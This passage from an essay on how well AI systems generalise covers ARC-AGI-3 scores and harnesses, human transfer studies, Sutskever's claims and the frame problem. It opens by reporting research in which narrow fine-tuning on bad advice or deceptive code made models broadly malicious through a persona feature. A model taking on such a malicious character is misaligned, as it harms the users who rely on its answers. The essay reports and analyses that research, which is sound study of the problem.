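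In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, even in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI traced much of the effect to patterns inside the network that correspond to a malicious character. They largely reversed it by training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

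This fits the idea that training draws out what the model learned in pretraining. A model that has read a lot of fiction and argument can already imitate a malicious character. One way to make deceptive code more likely is to make that character more likely, which also affects the model's answers about everything else. Logic training may improve maths in a similar way, by making the model more likely to work step by step.

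The matrices support the weak form of the claim that skill stays local, because the domains that gained most from training in other domains were mostly ones that pretraining had already covered. They can't establish the strong form, and the maths training that helped a model work out who was lying is some evidence against it. The broader claim that all effects of training stay local is false. A developer who trains a model on one narrow task can't assume that its behaviour on other tasks will stay the same, even where the new skill is useless.

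## Can models work out a situation whose rules nobody has told them?

In nearly all of those experiments, the researchers gave the model a question or written instructions. People in an unfamiliar situation often have to work out both the rules and the goal for themselves. The best-known tests of this ability in AI systems are the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019. On the newest test, the best score by an AI model rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 99.9 per cent in September.

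### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, finds the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A made-up example of a rule is "fill every closed shape with red". Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic ideas about objects and shapes, so memorised answers shouldn't help.

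*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces the newest test and gives the history of the earlier ones. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models with only pretraining did badly and still do. Scores rose in 2024, when the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent by adapting to the puzzles during the test, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 made progress by reasoning at length before answering.

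ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but rules that take several steps to work out. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90 per cent on both tests, as Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

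### 135 games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, or environments, which the foundation's developers made by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the only sign of success is that the game moves on to the next level. In Markov decision process terms, the player knows the action space but has to discover the transitions and the reward.

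The developers kept letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. They relied on ideas nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist and collide. To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both and still be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs. They also checked that random play would hardly ever win any level except the easy first one.

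Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test companies' models, and keeps a further 55 fully private for its competition. These 110 games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games it kept is based on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

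The score depends on the number of actions a player needs. For each level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions, and h is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

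For example, suppose an agent matches the human median on levels 1 and 3 of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never completes level 4. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 30 per cent

The original scoring was stricter. It used the second-best of ten players as the baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the revised rules, the best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5 per cent.

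### One game, step by step

One of the public games, known only as cd82, has a container, some paint and a target picture in the top left of the screen. A player who tries the keys will find that one turns the container and another dips it in the paint. To make progress, the player has to notice the picture and guess that the aim is to reproduce it. Knowing what the two keys do, the player can then plan to turn the container so that the paint goes on the correct side, dip it, and check the result against the picture. If the guess is right, the player can use the same rule on the next level.

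Within four moves, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered what the turning key did, and within six it had seen the effect of the paint key. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero on the game.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

This example comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which studied 160 runs on the public games. The foundation's staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent.

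In the most common failure, seen in the game cd82, the model correctly observed what an action did but never figured out how the game as a whole worked. In another game, cn04, Opus discovered that it had to rotate a shape and then place it. But it then pursued the wrong goal, making whole shapes overlap, and mistook changes in the top row of the screen for progress.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout. It compared cd82 to falling sand and to Flood-It, a game about filling a board with colour. The models then wasted actions on moves that made sense only in the familiar games. These resemblances are shortcuts in the earlier sense, because a game that looks like Breakout in the training data usually is Breakout.

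Sometimes a model won a level without learning the rules. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. The first level had fit both the right theory and the wrong one, as the cat and dog images with the red pixel did.

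ARC Prize also found that Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory, often a false one, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept moving on to others. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but then went on to suggest theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The study doesn't report how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5's official runs didn't return its reasoning, so the foundation used separate runs with a setting that encouraged the model to explain itself. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what determines its moves. The evidence from ka59 is stronger than most, because Opus's moves on the second level matched what its wrong theory would predict.

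### What the harness keeps

Some of these failures may be more simply explained by the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, OpenAI examined the official harness in July 2026 and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

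OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarised the record when it grew too long instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but Chollet largely accepted the point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objected to harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of it, but not to general settings available to every customer, as long as the settings and the cost are reported with the results.

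ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for managing memory. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve the hidden reasoning and compact long conversations.

### From under 1 per cent to nearly 100

The table shows how scores changed in 2026. The figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are from Alberto, and the one for Opus 5 is from The Decoder. The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation published the December scores with its competition results, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

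| Model | Official or standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

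In July, Alberto wrote that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. Models using the Provider Adapter saturated it in two months.

### Memory and reasoning

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
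| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, more thinking helped Astra a good deal from low effort upwards. But even at maximum effort, it did far worse than with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort. In these games, thinking longer about each move was a poor substitute for remembering what Astra had already worked out.

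Better memory can't explain all of the progress, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's July test and scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games without them. The adapter raised Astra's score to 99.9 per cent, but a weaker model with the same help would have scored far lower. The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) therefore overstates the harness's role.

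The difference between the harnesses also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the Provider Adapter both preserves hidden reasoning and changes how a long record is handled. With no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the gap is still more than 60 points, so much of the benefit may come from how the adapter handles a long record. Oddly, low effort scored worse than none with the standard harness. Perhaps the model writes more of its thinking in its visible notes when it can't reason privately, and the standard harness keeps those notes. ARC Prize would have to test the adapter's two features separately to find out.

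Which harness gives the fairer comparison with people is debatable. The people in the trials could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their situation. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and only that harness is the same for every company's model.

### How Astra played

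Astra's notes from the standard harness were very different from GPT-5.5's confused theories. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. One note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates, which way the player is facing and that they are carrying nothing. Astra wrote down part of its world model in these notes, whereas Richens and colleagues had to reconstruct one from an agent's choices.

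In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for the guards' patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Such a check could have exposed the wrong theory that Opus 4.7 carried into the second level of ka59. The people in the trials had no such tools, so the foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

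With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, which makes the result more impressive. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so these secondary figures are less certain than the main scores.

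Fewer actions also don't necessarily mean faster learning. Astra's score didn't depend on how long it took between moves, while people had limited time and received a bonus for each game they finished, with no reward for using fewer moves. It made sense for them to press a key just to see what happened. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

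### Systems that adapt during the test

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Four teams passed 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which nobody had done before. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, though the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed. Faisal writes that the winning systems can all run offline, without a large commercial model over the internet. He attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test.

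One way to adapt is test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters during the test. In the simplest version, it trains briefly on a puzzle's solved examples and then predicts the missing grid. The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, combined test-time training with artificially generated puzzles and a 4-billion-parameter model.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a cheap variant with no pretrained model. Vakde turns each pair of grids into a sequence of tokens and trains a small transformer from scratch on all the puzzles at once, including the examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. Each puzzle gets its own list of learned numbers, so the network can learn what the puzzles have in common while keeping their rules separate. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The system solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but only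 7 per cent of those from ARC-AGI-2. By December, another small model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

Program search adapts without changing any parameters. The system looks for a short program that turns the first grid into the second in every example, then runs it on the new grid. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, did this without a neural network and solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When they combined their program with the 2025 winner, the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard, compared with the winner's 24 per cent. ARC Prize (2025) had already identified the main theme of that year's entries as the refinement loop, a related method in which a system proposes a solution,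 checks it and uses the errors to improve it.

ARC-AGI-3 has no examples to train on, so a system has to collect its own evidence by playing. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs' entry for a prize in June used a small open model that plays by writing and running code. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the paper competition with a method that gives a model a complete record of its observations and actions and lets it search that record with code. This is another remedy for the memory loss that held back GPT-5.6 Sol.

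These results count against the view that a learning system can only apply what it absorbed in training. But the competitors knew the format of the test and designed their systems for it, so they did part of the generalising themselves. Such designs can be very narrow. In earlier experiments, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

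### Could practice explain the gains?

Companies can also prepare a model for a test by training it on similar material. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not the companies intended it. A company can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this until it has covered most kinds of puzzle that might come up. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC puzzles use those numbers for the colours, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the numbering.

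A company could do the same with games, since the 25 public ones show the format and current models can write simple games. The foundation wants its official scores to reflect systems without such preparation, but it can't inspect the training data. Astra used few actions, which is consistent with practice. For example, a person in the trials had to discover that a picture in the corner might be a target, while a model trained on thousands of similar games would already have learned this.

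However, practice would have to teach something fairly general to produce these scores. The semi-private games mostly work differently from the public ones, and the developers rejected games that were too similar to each other. Astra had to cope with new rules, whereas the CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels to cope with new levels of a single game. The difference in scores between the harnesses is also evidence against memorised solutions, because a model that already knew the games should have lost less when it couldn't keep its reasoning. It isn't evidence against a practised skill at exploring small games, because that skill would also depend on the model keeping its reasoning.

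There is little evidence from outside the test. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. But the game's cards come with written explanations, and people have written at length about its popular predecessor.

Even success at ARC-AGI-3 without practice would show only that a model can handle a limited kind of unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence, and that the games are deterministic and closed and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In a deterministic game, an action in a given state always has the same effect, so a player can learn what a key does there by pressing it once. If the key worked only some of the time, the player would need about 200 presses to be reasonably sure that it worked 60 per cent of the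 time rather than 50. Every game also has a designed goal, which at least two people in the trials reached in under half an hour, whereas the head teacher with falling attendance can't be sure that there is a solution to find.

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. If its format is also new, models finished before the release won't have been trained on similar tasks, so their scores will be better evidence than later ones of how much such training affects results.

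## Do people transfer what they learn any better?

Psychologists have tested for more than a century whether people transfer what they learn. The results depend heavily on how different the new task is from the old one, though people who complain that machines can't transfer what they learn usually assume that humans can.

### Practice with rectangles

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice at one task improves general powers such as attention and accuracy. In one experiment, six people guessed the areas of pieces of paper, including rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular shapes. They then made between 1,000 and 2,000 practice guesses on rectangles, checking the true area after each one, and took the original test again.

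Averaged over the six people, the error on rectangles fell from 14.0 to 7.2 square centimetres, while the error on other shapes fell only from 17.8 to 14.0. One person, known as Be., accounted for all the gain on other shapes. The other five averaged an error of 15.7 on those shapes both before and after practice, and two of the five got worse.

The subject Be. had learned to correct for a constant error, a habit that helps with any shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share "identical elements", such as a habit or an idea. He et al. found something similar in their transformer, where most of what transferred was a suitable step size.

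Thorndike and Woodworth also had people practise marking certain kinds of words on printed pages. After marking verbs for about 250 minutes, one person made half as many errors with verbs, but errors with other parts of speech rose from 15 to 50. Another person's errors with other parts of speech fell from 15 to 4 after practice with verbs. The pages varied in difficulty, and the psychologists warned against taking individual records too seriously.

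### Near and far transfer

Psychologists now distinguish near transfer, which occurs between closely related skills, from far transfer, which occurs between loosely related ones. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give the example of someone who studies algebra. Getting better at geometry as a result would be near transfer, and getting better at Chinese would be far transfer.

Gobet and Sala summarise their meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies of training in chess, music, video games and memory. Together these cover 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. They measure the effect of training as

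g = (trained group's mean − comparison group's mean) / standard deviation

The table shows the effects on far transfer. The last column includes only studies with an active control group, where the comparison group did some other activity and so might also have expected to improve. It also corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

| Training | All studies, uncorrected | Active control groups, corrected |
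|---|---|---|
| Chess (children) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Music (children) | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Working memory (adults) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games (adults) | 0.08 | −0.01 |

The uncorrected average effect for all kinds of training was 0.12, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 55 per cent of the comparison group. The corrected average was zero. Near transfer remained after similar checks, and its size seemed to depend on people's age. The result for chess is the least certain because only three samples had an active control group.

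Some other reviews are less negative. *Training Willpower* (2022) found that ten of the 16 meta-analyses it examined reported near transfer and four reported far transfer. But it defines far transfer broadly enough to include a memory exercise that helped people suppress a habitual response. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions* (2026) reviewed nine studies and found consistent near transfer, and some of them reported gains in mathematical fluency or classroom behaviour. But a 2024 review, *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, found no evidence that general cognitive training improves performance in sport.

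The evidence against far transfer from this kind of training is strong, but it applies less well to education as a whole, because most of the programmes were short. Many years of school could have effects that a few weeks of memory exercises do not have.

### The general and the tumour

People can also fail to use something they have just learned. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical problem. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8 per cent of students who worked without help found it.

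Other students first memorised three stories. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads to it, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. When the researchers hinted that one of the stories might help with the medical problem, 11 of 12 students found the solution. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, and probably only one of the three had used the story. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, so the students without a hint had the knowledge they needed but didn't notice it was relevant.

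The groups were small, but later work supports the result. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Pedone et al. (2001) give typical figures from Gick and Holyoak's experiments: about 10 per cent of people solve the problem without a story and 30 per cent with one, and a further 50 per cent solve it after a hint. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), novices in fields such as statistics and programming often reuse an earlier example from the same field, but people reuse examples much less between fields that look different.

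Whether people see a clue before or after trying a problem may affect whether they use it. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people did use a related clue without a hint when they came across it after failing to solve a problem. Gick and Holyoak had found no benefit from a similar order. Among students who read only the story about the general, 41 per cent solved the problem if they read the story first and 35 per cent if they had already attempted the problem.

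Language models can also have a skill and not use it. Li and colleagues' model, for example, solved most of a set of maths problems with one standard prompt and almost none with another. A low score on a new task may mean that a person or model lacks the skill, or that nothing in the question prompted its use. Repeating the test with a hint helps to distinguish the two.

### Learning a new video game

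The best evidence of a human advantage comes from tasks that people learn quickly from the start. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) asked 40 people to play, without instructions, a simple game in which a robot has to reach a princess while avoiding enemies and fire. They finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 actions. A reinforcement learning agent designed for games with rare rewards needed about 4 million.

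The researchers then redrew the game so that players could no longer recognise the objects. Another 40 people needed about 6,500 actions, while the agent still needed about 4 million. Recognising objects therefore explains part of the human advantage, but the agent needed about 600 times as many actions as people who couldn't recognise them. Those people still knew how gravity and arrow keys usually work, and that games have goals.

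In a larger game, the player had to fetch a key and take it to a door. Dubey and colleagues removed different visual cues and tested each version on 120 new people.

| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
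| Objects drawn as plain blocks and hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these cues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The larger game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so these results don't include a comparison with a machine.

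Misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did. People took 4.3 minutes when the objects were plain blocks, and 6.1 minutes when the researchers drew enemies and spikes as coins and ice cream and gave other objects similarly misleading pictures. In a separate game with hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. People rely on shortcuts too, and do badly when a familiar cue doesn't have its usual meaning.

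### Sutskever's claim

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains.

Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. In his comparison, a second student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Patel then asked what that student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever answered that some people have the "it" factor. This weakens the analogy, because if the second student was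 more talented from the start, her later success doesn't show that long practice made the first one narrow.

Sutskever also pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without a teacher scoring every attempt. He thinks people have a reliable internal sense of how well they are doing, which evolution may have built partly from emotions. But those ten hours come after years of other learning. He acknowledged that drivers start with excellent vision, and that he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five.

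His main argument concerns mathematics and programming. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared people for them directly. Since people still learn both well, he infers that people have a better general method of learning.

The video game experiments show a weakness in this argument. Video games are also recent, yet how fast people learn them depends heavily on much older knowledge about objects. Mathematics and programming could likewise draw on older abilities, such as language and a sense of space and quantity. Sutskever may still be right about the method of learning, but a skill being recent doesn't prove it.

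A commentary published on the day of the interview, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), agrees that models generalise inadequately but calls much of the discussion of evolution speculative. It questions one of Sutskever's examples, a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. The damage may have impaired the man's thinking directly. Sutskever said he had ideas about what models lack but could not discuss them freely, so outsiders can't assess his proposed solution. His company has raised $3 billion, so he has a commercial interest in the view that the field needs new ideas.

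### Is pretraining like childhood or evolution?

Patel suggested that pretraining might correspond to a person's first 15 years or so, or to the billions of years of evolution before that. Sutskever saw similarities with both but also large differences. He said that a 15-year-old has learned from a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply.

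Suppose a child hears 20,000 words a day, which comes to about 110 million by the age of 15. A model pretrained on ten trillion words has processed about 90,000 times as many. These figures are invented, and they leave out what the child has inherited and everything she has seen, touched and tried for herself. But the difference is still large enough to matter when comparing how much language each learner needs.

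It is hard to separate what people inherit from what they learn as children. Dubey and colleagues cite research showing that infants as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes. Infants start to group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at about 18 to 24 months. The cues that depend on the earliest of these abilities mattered most in the video game. This fits the idea that people build later knowledge on a few early expectations, but it doesn't show whether those expectations are innate.

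Pretraining is only a partial counterpart to childhood and evolution. Ignoring a model's pretraining makes it look much better at learning than it is. Comparing an adult with an untrained network makes people look better at learning than they are, because it ignores what the adult gained from childhood and evolution.

### Three different comparisons

Claims that people generalise better often combine how many examples a learner needs, how reliably it handles new cases, and whether what it learns in one subject helps in a very different one (far transfer). Of Sutskever's examples, the driver mainly illustrates learning from little practice, the coding model illustrates unreliability, and the two students concern whether skill in contests carries over to a career.

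People clearly need fewer examples than models do if the count includes pretraining. Their advantage is less certain when a pretrained model learns a new task during use. On most levels of ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

Reliability is a separate matter, as *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* also argues, because a learner can pick up a task quickly and still make occasional unexpected mistakes. People aren't always more reliable than models. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was more accurate on a single attempt than the human raters. But that test consists of short questions, so it doesn't measure whether a model can avoid restoring an old bug during a long piece of work.

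People are poor at far transfer, which means applying what they learned in one subject to a very different one. A chess player can start playing Go after a few minutes' explanation, but so can someone who has never played chess. Both rely on language and general knowledge, which AlphaZero never had. So AlphaZero's inability to use its chess training in Go is weak evidence that people transfer skill between subjects better than machines do.

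## Can a learned system grasp the wider problem around its task?

General knowledge also lets a chess player consider more than the game itself. A mother playing against her six-year-old may leave a piece undefended on purpose, because she wants him to enjoy chess. Winning is a local problem within a wider one, which is the situation in which the game takes place, including the purpose it should serve. AlphaZero can't make the mother's choice, because its reward is +1 for a win, whoever the opponent is.

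A Markov decision process, the kind of formal problem AlphaZero solves, has no action for questioning its own states, actions or rewards. If two situations give a learner the same observations and rewards after every possible sequence of actions, training produces the same policy in both, apart from chance, even if the situations differ in ways that matter greatly to people.

### A scheduler that makes patients wait longer

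In an invented example, three patients arrive at a hospital's scanning department at 9:00. Two need a 10-minute scan and can then go home. The third needs a 30-minute scan before an operation, and the surgeons have free slots at 9:30 and 11:30. The department trains a scheduler by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for each minute a patient waits for a scan.

| Order of scans | Waiting for scans | Waiting for surgery | Total |
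|---|---|---|---|
| Short, short, long | 30 minutes | 100 minutes | 130 minutes |
| Short, long, short | 50 minutes | 110 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Long, short, short | 70 minutes | 0 minutes | 70 minutes |

The scheduler learns to do the short scans first. Compared with doing the long scan first, this cuts the department's waiting time from 70 minutes to 30 but raises the hospital's total from 70 to 130. More training would only make the scheduler choose this order more reliably.

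Giving the scheduler the surgeons' timetable would change nothing, because the reward doesn't depend on it. Changing the reward to count all waiting may not be enough either. Suppose the 9:30 slot is free on only half of all days, and the scheduler has no data on which. On a day without the slot, total waiting is 190 minutes if the long scan goes first and 130 if the short ones do. Both orders then average 130 minutes over all days, so the new reward alone doesn't help. A scheduler with both the timetable and the new reward can put the long scan first only on the days when this reduces waiting, and its average falls to 100 minutes.

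A human scheduler with the same target could make the same mistake. But a surgeon could call her to complain, and she could conclude that the target was wrong. The learned scheduler has no way to receive the complaint, so someone else has to notice the problem and redesign the task.

### Small worlds and large ones

The statistician Leonard Savage put a similar limit on his own theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person gives each possible state of the world a probability and picks the action with the highest expected value to her. When she learns something new, she updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Savage thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside what he called a small world.

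*Making decisions in large worlds* recounts how Leonard Savage used two proverbs to explain the difference between small and large worlds. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large world you can't cross some bridges until you come to them.

Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent. To achieve this, she has to consider everything she might later learn, work out what she would then believe, and adjust those beliefs until they agree. Even 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million possible combinations. In science, nobody can list the facts in advance. Isaac Newton could not reasonably have allowed for the discovery that speeds close to that of light don't simply add together.

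The scheduler's problem is a small world because its designers fixed the possible states beforehand. But Savage's argument applies to any reasoner with limited time, including people, so it doesn't show that computers have a special weakness. Language models, like people, can respond to possibilities that nobody listed for them. In practice, this means they aren't confined to a small world, though we still lack a theory of how to choose rationally in a large one.

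### Which facts matter?

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem, a difficulty with representing actions in formal logic. Programmers had to state what each action changes, for example that pulling a wagon moves it. They also had to state what it doesn't change, or the program couldn't infer that the walls stay the same colour when the wagon moves. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, listing what doesn't change could take nearly 100,000 statements. Logicians have since found compact ways to say that everything else stays the same, which largely solves the original version of the problem.

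The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a broader version of this problem in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes while it is still doing so, just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but its bomb goes off while it is still setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones.

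McCarthy and Hayes's version of the frame problem concerns hand-written logical rules, while Dennett's concerns any system that has to examine facts one at a time to decide whether they matter. Language models don't keep a list of facts to check, and a current one would easily notice the danger of the bomb on the wagon in Dennett's example. They still sometimes misjudge relevance. Models from 2023 and 2024 did much worse on school mathematics problems when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence that had no effect on the answer. But the frame problem gives no reason why training can't keep making these errors less frequent.

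The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that rules could never settle what is relevant, because every rule needs further rules about when to apply it. "Scan urgent patients first" needs a definition of urgent, which will have exceptions of its own. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, so some things simply strike them as important.

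That argument was mainly about hand-written rules, and language models are largely an answer to it because they learn without such rules. But in 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart extended it to neural networks, arguing that a network would generalise as people do only if it had a similar body and shared people's needs, desires and emotions. The pneumonia networks that learned to recognise hospitals fit this prediction, since they generalised in a way no doctor would. Language models are evidence against it, because they have learned a great deal about what matters to people from text alone.

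### Reckoning and judgment

The argument in Brian Cantwell Smith's 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* also covers machine learning. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same subject, Smith uses "reckoning" for the calculating intelligence found in both hand-written programs and learned models. The University of Toronto, where he teaches, describes judgment as deliberative thought based on ethical commitment and responsible action.

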